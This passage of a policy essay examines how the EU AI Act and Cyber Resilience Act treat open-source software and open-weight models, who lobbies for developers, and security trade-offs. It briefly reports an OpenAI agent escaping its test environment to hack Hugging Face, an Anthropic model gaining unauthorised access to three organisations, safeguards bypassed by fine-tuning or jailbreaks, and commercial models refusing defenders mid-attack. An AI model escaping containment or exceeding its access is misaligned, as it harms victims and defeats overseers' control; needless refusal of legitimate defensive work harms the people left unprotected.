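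If modifiers don't know the original compute and can't estimate it, they have to use a third of the general threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly sixty times stricter than the threshold based on the 70-billion-parameter model's actual compute. Open-source providers do not have to supply documentation to companies that build on their models, so the exemption can leave modifiers without the compute figure they need.

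The compute rule of thumb protects small developers, and the Commission says that few modifications may currently meet it. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because someone can weaken a model's safeguards with very little additional training. Under the general principle, this person might become a provider by changing the model's systemic risk, but under the compute test they probably would not.

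### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a volunteer group with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission would have to take the group's circumstances into account, whereas the CRA exempts open-source stewards from fines altogether.

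The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, does not name the recipients.

The best-known case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin's *‘AI must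 remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports.

Neither case tests the open-source exemption. No provider is publicly known to have been investigated or fined over an open-weight model, although some may have received the August requests. Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, which covers many well-known open models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

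Enforcement against open-source systems may be slower still, because it depends largely on national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Anyone can now complain to the AI Office about matters within its powers, and companies that build on general-purpose models have a separate channel. A company building on an exempt open model could complain about a missing copyright policy, for example, but not about missing technical documentation.

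The Commission's toughest power is also the least suited to open-weight models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that, in extreme cases, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". OpenAI or Anthropic could comply by switching off access to a model, but the provider of an open-weight model could only remove the files from its own pages and ask other websites to do the same.

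## Whom do open-source lobbyists speak for?

The maintainer of the date library is now largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), partly because of lobbying by people who never asked what the maintainer wanted. Foundations, associations and companies negotiated in the name of open source, but most of the affected developers had no say in choosing them. An official who receives a letter from "the community" therefore has to work out whom the signatories can speak for.

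An organisation can represent developers in three senses. Developers may have authorised it, by electing its leaders or by joining an association they are free to leave. Its staff and leaders may resemble developers, for instance because they also maintain code unpaid. Or it may serve developers' interests, by getting them rules that leave them better off. An organisation can represent developers in one of these senses but not another. A children's charity may serve children very well although no child voted for it or sits on its board, and an elected leader who misreads a draft law can harm the people who elected them.

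### Who pays and who votes

Small volunteer projects rarely lobbied on their own. Debian's developers discussed the CRA, and WordPress and three other website-building projects wrote a letter, but these are some of the largest community projects. Most CRA lobbying came from charities such as the Open Source Initiative (OSI), foundations that companies join and pay for, associations of small software firms such as France's CNLL, and companies such as GitHub. The AI Act campaign involved a different mix of organisations. Eight signed the letter to Parliament's negotiators in April 2023, and six of them signed the longer joint paper that July. Both groups included two platform companies and two research groups with volunteer roots, and the other signatories were non-profits. No association of small firms signed either document.

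The table shows where the main organisations got their money around the time of the campaigns and who chose their leaders. It includes the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a German charity that campaigns for users' freedom to study and change software.

| Organisation | Kind | Main income | Who chooses the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation Europe | Foundation with corporate members | Membership fees | Its parent, the Linux Foundation, where the largest members appoint directors |
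| Eclipse Foundation | Foundation with corporate members | Membership fees | The largest members appoint directors; smaller members and developers elect others |
| Apache Software Foundation | Charity | Corporate sponsors, donations | Individual members |
| Python Software Foundation | Charity | Sponsors, conference income, donations | Individual members |
| OSI | Charity | Sponsors, donations, grants | The board, after members and affiliated groups vote on candidates |
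| OpenForum Europe | Think tank | EU grants and other sources | Its members, all of them individuals |
| FSFE | Charity | Donations, grants | Members of the association |
| GitHub | Company | Customers | Microsoft |
| Hugging Face | Company | Investors, customers | Founders and investors |
| EleutherAI | Research non-profit | Donations and grants, some from AI companies | Its own board |
| LAION | Research non-profit | Donations, public research money | Members of the association |

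An organisation can take corporate money and still answer to individuals. Companies supply much of the income of the Apache and Python foundations, but individual members elect both boards. At Linux Foundation Europe, by contrast, the participants are organisations, in four tiers from platinum to associate, and individual Linux developers have no vote. Linux Foundation Europe says its Policy Committee brings together the participants' own policy teams, so companies' lobbyists have a regular place in its discussions of EU law.

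The Eclipse Foundation is in between. Its *A message from the Executive Director* reports 304 member organisations and 2,170 committers, the developers who may change a project's code directly. Committers elect some of the directors, but the largest member organisations get board seats automatically.

The EU's Transparency Register, a public list in which lobbyists declare their staff and spending, is less useful than it should be because organisations that call themselves non-commercial have not had to state a lobbying budget since September 2021. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL*, which reproduces the think tank's entry as of April 2024, therefore shows no lobbying costs. It lists eleven lobbyists, equal to 9.75 full-time posts. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* lists only 6.7 full-time posts for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

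OpenForum Europe lists more lobbying staff than Microsoft but has far less money. Its entire budget for 2021 was €370,573, whereas Microsoft declared at least €7 million for EU lobbying alone in the year to June 2024. Microsoft's entry also lists 221 meetings with commissioners, their close advisers or heads of department. OpenForum Europe's lists six, the last of them in February 2019, before the Commission had proposed either law. It had better access to Parliament than to the Commission, with three of its staff holding entry passes at some point in 2023. All these figures need some caution because registrants supply almost all the data themselves and, as LobbyFacts warns, nobody may have checked it.

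OpenForum Europe coordinated much of the CRA campaign, so it matters who funds it. Two Commission grants made up about 18% of its 2021 budget, and the register does not list the sources of the rest. All the association's members are individuals, so no company can vote in it, but outsiders can't tell from the register whether companies pay for its work.

Even Microsoft's budget is a small part of the total. LobbyControl's *REPORT LOBBY LEAGUE 2026* (2026) lists 173 companies and industry associations that each spend €1 million or more a year on EU lobbying. Their declared spending totals €381.75 million.

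### The "fourth sector"

Simon Phipps of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that no traditional interest group, however well-intentioned, could have represented open-source developers. In OSI's *Modern EU policies need the voices of the fourth sector*, he says the EU sees society as three sectors. Companies have trade associations, workers have unions and professional bodies, and consumers have consumer associations and other civil society groups. An open-source developer belongs partly to all three. The date library's maintainer, for example, makes a product, does the work on it and uses other people's free code every day. Phipps calls people in this position the fourth sector and includes video streamers and self-published musicians in it.

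Phipps's main argument is that each traditional group defends one of the developer's roles and opposes another. A consumer association wants somebody to be responsible when a thermostat fails, and a carelessly written law could put that responsibility on the maintainer of a software library in the thermostat. A trade association represents the thermostat company, which would like the maintainer to provide quick fixes for free. A union negotiates with employers, but nobody employs the maintainer to work on the library. Phipps concludes that consultations which rely on these groups are "guaranteed to fail".

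Developers' mixed roles as sellers, workers and buyers explain why existing groups fit them badly, but not why they couldn't found a better one. Farmers and freelancers have the same mix of roles, and they have associations of their own. Industry bodies also represented developers to some extent in 2023, when the four website-building projects endorsed comments on the CRA from two of them. Companies wanted free code to keep coming, so they agreed with developers that volunteers shouldn't carry a manufacturer's duties. Companies had no similar reason to ask for a rule that would make manufacturers pay maintainers, and the CRA contains no such rule.

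The category is also very wide. A musician may want strict copyright while a Wikipedia editor wants free reuse, and anyone who spoke for both would have the divided loyalties that Phipps finds in trade associations. His argument works better for open-source developers alone. He had made that narrower case when he criticised the CRA's impact assessment. In that criticism, the Open Source Initiative described open source as "a social movement with software artifacts and market consequences". Officials who talk only to companies learn about the market consequences but not the social movement.

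Aertsen warned that a neatly organised community is probably just its industry part. The April 2023 letter on the CRA partly supports this. Four of its twelve signatories were business associations, and Linux Foundation Europe and Eclipse both depend on corporate members. But the Apache and Python foundations are also well organised, and individuals elect their boards. Good organisation is therefore a weak sign of industry control, and it is more useful to check who has a vote.

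The warning has become more relevant since he wrote it. Eclipse Foundation (2025) describes a working group on regulatory compliance that includes companies, developers and more than 20 open-source foundations. Officials who wanted a single contact for open source now nearly have one, so they have less reason to look for anyone outside the group.

### Foundations and small firms give different advice

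Early in 2026, several of these organisations answered the Commission's questions about its planned open-source strategy. CNLL spoke for more than 300 small and medium-sized French companies. It wants public authorities to buy open-source software unless they can justify another choice, and to prefer European firms for services such as hosting and support. For critical systems, it wants the main contractor to have its headquarters in Europe and not be subject to foreign governments' orders.

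*Linux Foundation Europe's response to the European Commission's public consultation* (Grzegorzewska, 2026) warned against initiatives such as "Software made in Europe". It argued that Europe lacks the time, money and skilled people to rebuild what global projects already offer, and should gain influence by contributing to them. CNLL partly agrees, since it also considers a "buy European" rule for code unworkable and wants European preference to apply only to services.

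Each group's position benefits its members. CNLL's companies would win contracts over American rivals, and American technology companies are among the Linux Foundation's largest members. The date library's maintainer doesn't bid for public contracts and has little at stake either way.

Both organisations nevertheless made requests that would help the maintainer. CNLL proposed a European fund of at least €350 million over seven years, which would pay maintainers directly for work such as security audits and exclude commercial products. Grzegorzewska supported direct funding for smaller or more critical projects. CNLL also asked the Commission to assess how each new digital law would affect foundations, individual developers and projects led by small firms. A business association would not ask for this if Phipps were entirely right, but CNLL's members have their own reason to do so, because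 they build on volunteers' code and suffer when volunteers give up.

Software companies and volunteer maintainers also have different interests in who gets paid for public contracts. CNLL wants authorities to split contracts so that the company publishing the software is paid separately from the firm that installs it. This would help a company with a finished product, but it would probably do nothing for the maintainers of the hundreds of libraries inside that product unless the company chose to pass money on.

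OSI's independent European chapter describes a far larger constituency of companies, charities, foundations and individual developers (OSI Europe Foundation, 2026). It argues that a law affecting one of these groups will inevitably affect the others. This is a reasonable argument for consulting the chapter, but groups that depend on each other can still want different things. For example, the chapter complains in the same submission that most companies using open-source components contribute neither code nor money. The chapter is also a Dutch *stichting*, a legal form without members, so developers cannot vote its leaders out.

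Four non-profits that write internet infrastructure software avoided the problem of needing a mandate to speak for others. ISC's *Joint response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* introduces them simply as the organisations that develop and maintain certain programs.

### Developers who don't know they are exempt

If the campaigners were in close touch with the people they spoke for, those people should know roughly what the CRA means for them. The Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) have surveyed this twice. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports on the second survey, an online questionnaire from January 2026 with 843 respondents. The organisers found them among Linux Foundation subscribers, in partner communities and on social media. The first survey, a year earlier, had 685 respondents.

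| Answer | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **All respondents** | **685** | **843** |
| Not familiar with the CRA at all | 36% | 42% |
| Slightly familiar | 26% | 24% |
| **Non-commercial developers** | **126** | **109** |
| "Yes, I believe I may be impacted as a contributor" | 17% | 13% |
| "Possibly, but I'm not sure" | 59% | 61% |
| Clear information would reassure me | 75% | 59% |
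| It depends on the guidance | 20% | 36% |

The top two answers for 2026 add up to the 66% reported in the press. Muncaster (2026) describes the finding correctly in the text of *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, but the headline overstates it, since people who are slightly familiar with a law have heard of it. The 66% also does not measure readiness, which Lawson's team asked manufacturers about separately. Of those manufacturers, 41% expected to comply fully by December 2027, and 39% did not know when they would.

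The rise from 62% to 66% is small and could be due to chance, or to the second survey reaching more people outside the usual circles. But awareness clearly did not improve much, even though the foundations ran courses and published guides that year. Even among European respondents, 62% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act. The organisers recruited partly through their own subscribers, so maintainers with no link to any foundation probably know even less.

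The answers from non-commercial developers are better evidence about representation. Two years after a trilogue deal that exempted most such developers, about three quarters of the 109 thought the Act applied to them or might. Some may have been right, for example because they sell a paid edition. But most were probably worrying about duties they don't have, and 6% were considering whether to contribute less or stop. The foundations had served these developers' interests but had not managed to tell them about the exemption.

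Lawson writes that the need for clear information was as acute as in 2025, but developers' views seem to have changed. Fewer were sure that information would reassure them, and more wanted to see the guidance first. The Commission published its draft guidance two months after the survey and the final version in July, so a third survey could show whether official examples work better than the foundations' explanations.

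Among respondents who knew something about the CRA, 39% had learned about it from open-source foundations and 25% from official EU channels. This is evidence in the foundations' favour, although the way the organisers recruited respondents must have raised the 39% figure. But 48% of those asked about the Linux Foundation's and OpenSSF's own CRA projects did not know any of them.

The survey also covered 28 open-source stewards. Half said they needed money to meet the requirements, and 39% said they needed legal help. Only 61% had a security policy for their projects, compared with 74% of 34 stewards a year earlier. Lawson considers stewards on track, which is too favourable a reading of these figures, even allowing for the small sample. The large foundations that negotiated in 2023 mostly had security policies already, and may have underestimated how much work the "light" duties would be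 for smaller organisations.

### To whom do open-source projects answer?

Lobbyists for volunteer projects face a further difficulty because the projects often have no clear way to decide what they want. In October 2025, 24 researchers and practitioners discussed this problem at Carnegie Mellon University. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock et al., 2025) summarises the meeting, which opened with a talk by a Microsoft manager. The meeting produced opinions from experienced people rather than measurements.

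The participants found it unclear how projects identify their stakeholders, learn what they need and answer to them. In a narrow sense, only contributors have a stake, because they do the work. A wider view includes users, who may still expect basic things, such as being able to change a default password, even though open-source licences disclaim all responsibility. Whoever lobbies for a project has to choose between these views. A lobbyist who speaks only for contributors can ask for fewer duties, but one who also speaks for a hospital that runs the code has to ask who will fix it.

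According to Sharma and colleagues, many projects are "benevolent dictatorships", in which a few leaders set the direction and try to keep the others motivated. A letter from the head of such a project is no more authorised by its contributors than a letter from a foundation. Debian's leader has a stronger claim to speak for its developers, because they elect the leader every year.

More formal structures would help outsiders, and the participants wanted projects to have a "front door" for companies and other groups. But they warned that a core group of representatives can gather power without good reason and divide the community. The Rust programming language project tries to avoid this by giving separate teams responsibility for parts of the language, and by running a programme of project goals through which outsiders can get involved. This may work well for a company that wants a feature,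 but an EU negotiator who needs an answer within days would still prefer a single point of contact.

Many large companies have an office that manages relations with open-source projects. Its staff represent the projects' interests to the company and the company's interests to the projects. They may well resemble volunteer maintainers, and some maintain projects themselves, but their employer decides what they can say to EU policymakers.

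### What each kind of organisation can claim

| Kind | Who authorises it | Does it resemble volunteer maintainers? | When does it serve their interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project | Its contributors, if they vote | Yes | When it finds the time to lobby |
| Charity with individual voters | Its members | Often, at board level | Usually, if they work on projects like its own |
| Foundation with corporate members | Mainly the companies | Developers do, policy staff less so | When companies also benefit |
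| Association of small firms | Its member firms | Partly, since some owners write code | When firms depend on volunteers' work |
| Company | Its owners | Some employees do | When it fits the business |

Think tanks and charities without voting members can't claim that developers authorised them to speak, so officials have to judge them by the quality of their evidence. Companies are in much the same position when they speak for their users. Hugging Face says its community's needs inform its policy work, and its 2023 proposals did help research groups such as EleutherAI. But people who upload models to its website cannot vote on what it tells legislators.

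The many small open-source projects have not authorised any of these organisations to speak for them. The date library's maintainer, for example, has not joined any organisation or voted for any representative. Lobbyists sometimes serve such maintainers' interests anyway, as the CRA exemption shows, but the maintainers have no way to correct a lobbyist who misrepresents them.

OSI Europe Foundation wants the Commission to set up an expert group that represents companies, foundations, communities and individual developers. The seats for individual developers would be the hardest to fill. If the foundations nominate people, they will probably pick developers they already know. The Commission could instead invite maintainers at random from a list of widely used libraries and pay them for their time. These maintainers would have no mandate either, but they would resemble the long tail far more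 closely than anyone who took part in the negotiations.

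## Do open-source interests match the public's interest in safety?

A lobbyist can win everything a date library's maintainer wants, and the hospital that runs the library can still end up less safe. The campaigns made two kinds of demands. Some were for relief, meaning fewer duties or more time to meet them. Others were for better safety rules, which would protect users or bystanders whether or not they saved the campaigners any work.

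| Law | Demand | Who made it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Exempt non-commercial open source more clearly | Foundations, small non-profits, business associations | Relief |
| CRA | Exempt open source because anyone can inspect it | OpenForum Europe | Relief |
| CRA | Exempt projects that meet extra security conditions | NLnet Labs and three other non-profits | Both |
| CRA | Give companies longer to report attacks, and limit what governments may do with the reports | Open-source and digital-rights groups | Both |
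| CRA | Make manufacturers pay for the security of the components they use | Bert Hubert | Better rules |
| AI Act | Exempt open-source AI, except for high-risk uses | GitHub | Relief |
| AI Act | Extend the exemption to general-purpose models | Eight organisations, April 2023 | Relief |
| AI Act | Basic duties for all foundation models, heavier ones for some | Coalition of July 2023 | Both |

Only one of these demands asked for better rules without any relief, and it came from an individual programmer. The others weren't necessarily selfish. NLnet Labs and its allies argued that the cost of proving compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) would come out of their budget for handling vulnerabilities. If so, relief would have made users safer too. The argument is plausible for a small team, but almost any supplier could use it against almost any duty, so officials also need to ask what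 would protect users once the duty is gone.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Under the draft CRA, a company had to tell the authorities within 24 hours if attackers were exploiting a flaw in its product. Eleven organisations objected in EDRi's June 2023 letter, *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less*. Most were digital-rights groups, but the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the Free Software Foundation Europe and F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, also signed. The signatories expected companies would rarely have a fix ready within a day, so dozens of government agencies could hold an up-to-date list of unrepaired flaws.

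The signatories wanted to keep technical details out of the reports, bar governments from using the flaws for spying or attacks, require agencies to secure the data, and protect researchers who act in good faith. These changes would have improved the rules. The signatories also wanted to ease the burden on companies by giving them a reasonable time to fix a flaw before handing over its details, unless users had been harmed or the incident was substantial. The letter gave 90 days as typical.

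In October, a group of security experts went further and asked legislators to delete the reporting duty or limit it to flaws that already had a fix (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). Under the second option, companies would report within 72 hours of the fix becoming public. The letter had 56 signatories, including Google's Vint Cerf and people from the security companies ESET and Rapid7, according to SC Magazine's *EU urged to reconsider Cyber Resilience Act’s breach reporting within 24 hours*.

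The experts feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance and that criminals or foreign states would steal them. They also thought researchers might stop telling companies about flaws if every disclosure led to many official notifications. They wrote that a skilled attacker can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. DOT Europe (2023), an industry association, had raised similar concerns a week earlier. ISPAB, a board that advises the US government on information security, also raised similar concerns after a Commission official briefed it later in October.

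AI has made this worry more serious since then. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A leaked list of flaws would therefore be more useful to criminals now than it would have been in 2023, even if it contained few details.

But the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so secrecy may keep others from exploiting a flaw but won't stop the current attack. If a national response team hears of an attack on the thermostats, it can look for the same attack elsewhere and tell a hospital to disconnect them, even without a fix. The October proposal would have given the team no right to hear about the attack until the fix was public, when its help would matter least.

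Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer late reporting. *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (Risto, Sethi and Katara, 2025) surveyed seven large manufacturers and five of their consultancies or partners. Participants considered 24 hours a tight deadline, and many had little experience with this kind of reporting.

The legislators kept the deadline but allowed the national team that receives a report to delay, in exceptional circumstances, passing it on. The safeguards in the June letter deserved support whatever the deadline. The case for waiting was much weaker, and waiting was the part that would have saved companies work.

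### Sharing fixes with the maintainer

The duty on manufacturers to share their fixes has a clearer public benefit. If the thermostat company repaired the date library only in its own product, the hospital's booking system would stay vulnerable. One flaw in a shared component can affect several kinds of critical infrastructure at once, according to *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024). The interests of open source and the public match almost completely on this rule, because the maintainer gets free help and users get safer software, while the manufacturer bears the cost.

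The main danger is that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, describes a test with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

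Firefox's developers can send an update straight to their users. The date library's maintainer can't update anyone's thermostat, so the dangerous period after a fix appears could be much longer. The company therefore has a good reason to send its fix privately and agree on a release date with the maintainer. The risk doesn't justify keeping the fix to itself, because attackers may find the flaw anyway.

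Sharing also protects people only if the library's other users install the new version. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) makes this point about PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released updates for two critical flaws that could let attackers run their own code on servers. The article argues that investment in open-source projects and responsibility for installing their fixes "must advance together". The open-source campaigns focused on what maintainers should not have to do and said much less about how fixes would reach users.

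### Public documentation instead of an outside audit

Under the CRA, products such as open-source firewalls can skip outside assessment if their technical documentation is public. Supporters of this rule can point out that an assessor examines a product once, while independent researchers can re-examine public code whenever it changes. Assessors are also scarce, and Risto and colleagues cite a paper that calls for significantly more of them. Requiring an outside assessment for every open-source firewall might therefore delay security improvements.

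But the right to inspect code does not give anyone the time or skill to do it. PHP's code had been public for decades, yet early signs of the problem behind one of the October flaws emerged from follow-up work on a 2024 audit. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, had paid for that audit.

The PHP case supports paid security audits more than the CRA's outside assessments, because an assessor who checks a product against legal requirements might have missed the same flaw. Even so, this provision is the weakest of the three from the public's point of view. Companies that sell open-source products save money, and nobody has to show that a competent person has read the documentation. The provision would have served the public much better with regular public funding for audits of the most widely used products.

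### The xz backdoor

The CRA leaves most maintainers free to ignore a vulnerability report. Forcing an unpaid person to respond would be unfair and probably useless, but the safety of the code's users still depends on that person's spare time.

Attackers took advantage of this with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid and said in 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Several people, who may have been fake identities created for the attack, complained about slow progress and urged him to share control. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since 2021 and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given its author control of some Linux servers.

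Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and issued a warning on 29 March, before the new versions had reached most stable Linux systems.

Openness helped Freund because he could examine the code himself. But he found the backdoor by chance, and part of the code that activated it was in the downloadable release and not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. A second trusted maintainer with paid hours would have made the attack harder. Neither a CE mark nor an exemption from one would have given Collin more time.

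### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix after seven months.

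The count comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and is probably too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) itself lists 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its ledger showed 202. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. But even if the true number of fixes in open-source projects were four times the count, more than 80% of the reported flaws would still be unfixed.

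Many reports also turn out to be wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both the AI and maintainers, the AI rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%.

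Checking such reports takes the same scarce expertise as fixing the flaws they describe. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Those maintainers volunteered for the extra work, but Garrity is right that this approach moves much of the checking from a rich company to open-source projects.

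Money can help with this. The PHP Foundation, which pays people to work on the language, says funded engineers made October's intensive repairs possible, though it also admits to limited resources and weak decision-making. Ruohonen and colleagues found that new EU funds for implementing its cybersecurity laws seemed to exclude open-source projects. On funding, maintainers and the public want the same thing. Relief from duties spared volunteers a burden they could not carry, but it did not give them more time for maintenance.

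### The safety case for open weights

Releasing an AI model can itself create a danger, which makes it harder to judge whose interests the release serves. The coalition behind Open Future's letter argued in 2023 that direct access to models lets academics, regulators and the public examine their weaknesses. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, similarly states that some safety research needs access to the weights, including part of its own work on model transparency. Users can also run an open-weight model privately and rely on it staying the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

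Hugging Face provided a practical example in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this didn't work, according to Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) attributes the failure to a refusal. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

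Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise the story, but the difficulty was real. A safeguard that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers may block defenders during an emergency. AI companies could partly address this by giving vetted defenders access in advance, although smaller organisations might struggle to get it.

Open weights also put downward pressure on prices. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Cheap models help schools and small companies, but they also help criminals.

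Experience since the summer offers some further support. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached similar hacking ability, and little had changed more than a month after its release. "Black October" followed, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that included the PHP flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points out that a working attack is only one step towards real harm. In the Firefox test, for example, an attacker would still have needed people to visit a malicious website.

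### The safety case against releasing them

Once developers release a model's weights, they cannot recall them. As AISI notes, they also permanently lose the ability to monitor how people use the model or block those who misuse it. The safeguards inside the model may not last either.

Open models also often have poor safeguards to begin with. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks involving cyberattacks and potentially harmful biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still fix their models.

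How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Three comparisons from 2026 measured how far the best one trailed the closed leaders:

| Who measured | What they compared | Best open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer | Hacking ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

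The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the December figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The tests differ, so the table does not show a trend. AISI did find a trend in its own results, since open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. The Glasswing figures suggest that the delay is too short. Anthropic began the project in April, and in Lambert's judgement an open model had caught up with Mythos by early autumn. In November the ledger still listed thousands of reported flaws without a fix. The safety of an open-weight release therefore depends partly on the spare time of people like Stenberg, and AI developers don't have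 to consult them before publishing a model.

Developers can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

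The approach suits open weights because it limits what the model has learned instead of relying on it to refuse. It also has a drawback, which Moonshot accepted voluntarily. But the share of tasks the model failed rose only from 9.5% to 19%, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A model that is good at programming probably learns much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code.

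For research models like those EleutherAI published, the benefits of openness are clear and the added danger is small. For the most capable models, I can't judge how soon serious harm will come, and neither can anyone who has watched for only a few months. Because releasing them is irreversible, the decision needs better evidence than the absence of a disaster so far.

### When open-source groups can speak for the public

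Open-source groups represent the public well when a bad rule would hurt both. Maintainers know how fixes spread, which reports waste their time and where a well-meant deadline could expose users. Few officials or consumer groups could have explained this in 2023. Maintainers' advice deserves particular trust when following it would not ease their own obligations. For example, banning governments from exploiting reported flaws would be worthwhile even if every company still had to report within 24 hours.

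Open-source groups have a conflict of interest when they ask to be exempted from a check that protects other people. Companies that sell open-source firewalls save money by assessing their own products, while their customers bear the risk of a missed flaw. Hugging Face benefits when more developers publish models on its website. If a thief uses one of those models to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never have heard of the model and has no place in a coalition of developers and platforms.

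The 2023 AI coalition accepted some duties that were inconvenient for its own members, but it also wanted to spare many non-commercial developers extensive safety testing. The final AI Act limits this conflict between open-source interests and public safety by ending the open-source exemptions where systemic risk begins. To decide exactly where that line should be, legislators need advice from people who neither publish the models nor earn money from hosting them.

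## Who gets a say after a law is passed?

Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system has to reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights until what remains is "acceptable". Legislators did not define how much risk is acceptable and left such details to technical standards, along with much of what counts as secure software under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). People who missed the negotiations therefore have a second chance to influence both laws, if they can reach the committees and officials who fill in the details.

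### Why an exempt maintainer should care about standards

*The EU Cyber Resilience Act and Software Standards* (Vilas Gomez, 2026) counts 41 harmonised standards that the Commission has requested for the CRA. Horizontal standards set general principles for all products, and vertical standards add rules for riskier types, such as password managers and routers. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Help us improve the EU Cyber Resilience Act Standards!*, the maker of a riskier product must either follow the vertical standard or go through much more burdensome tests.

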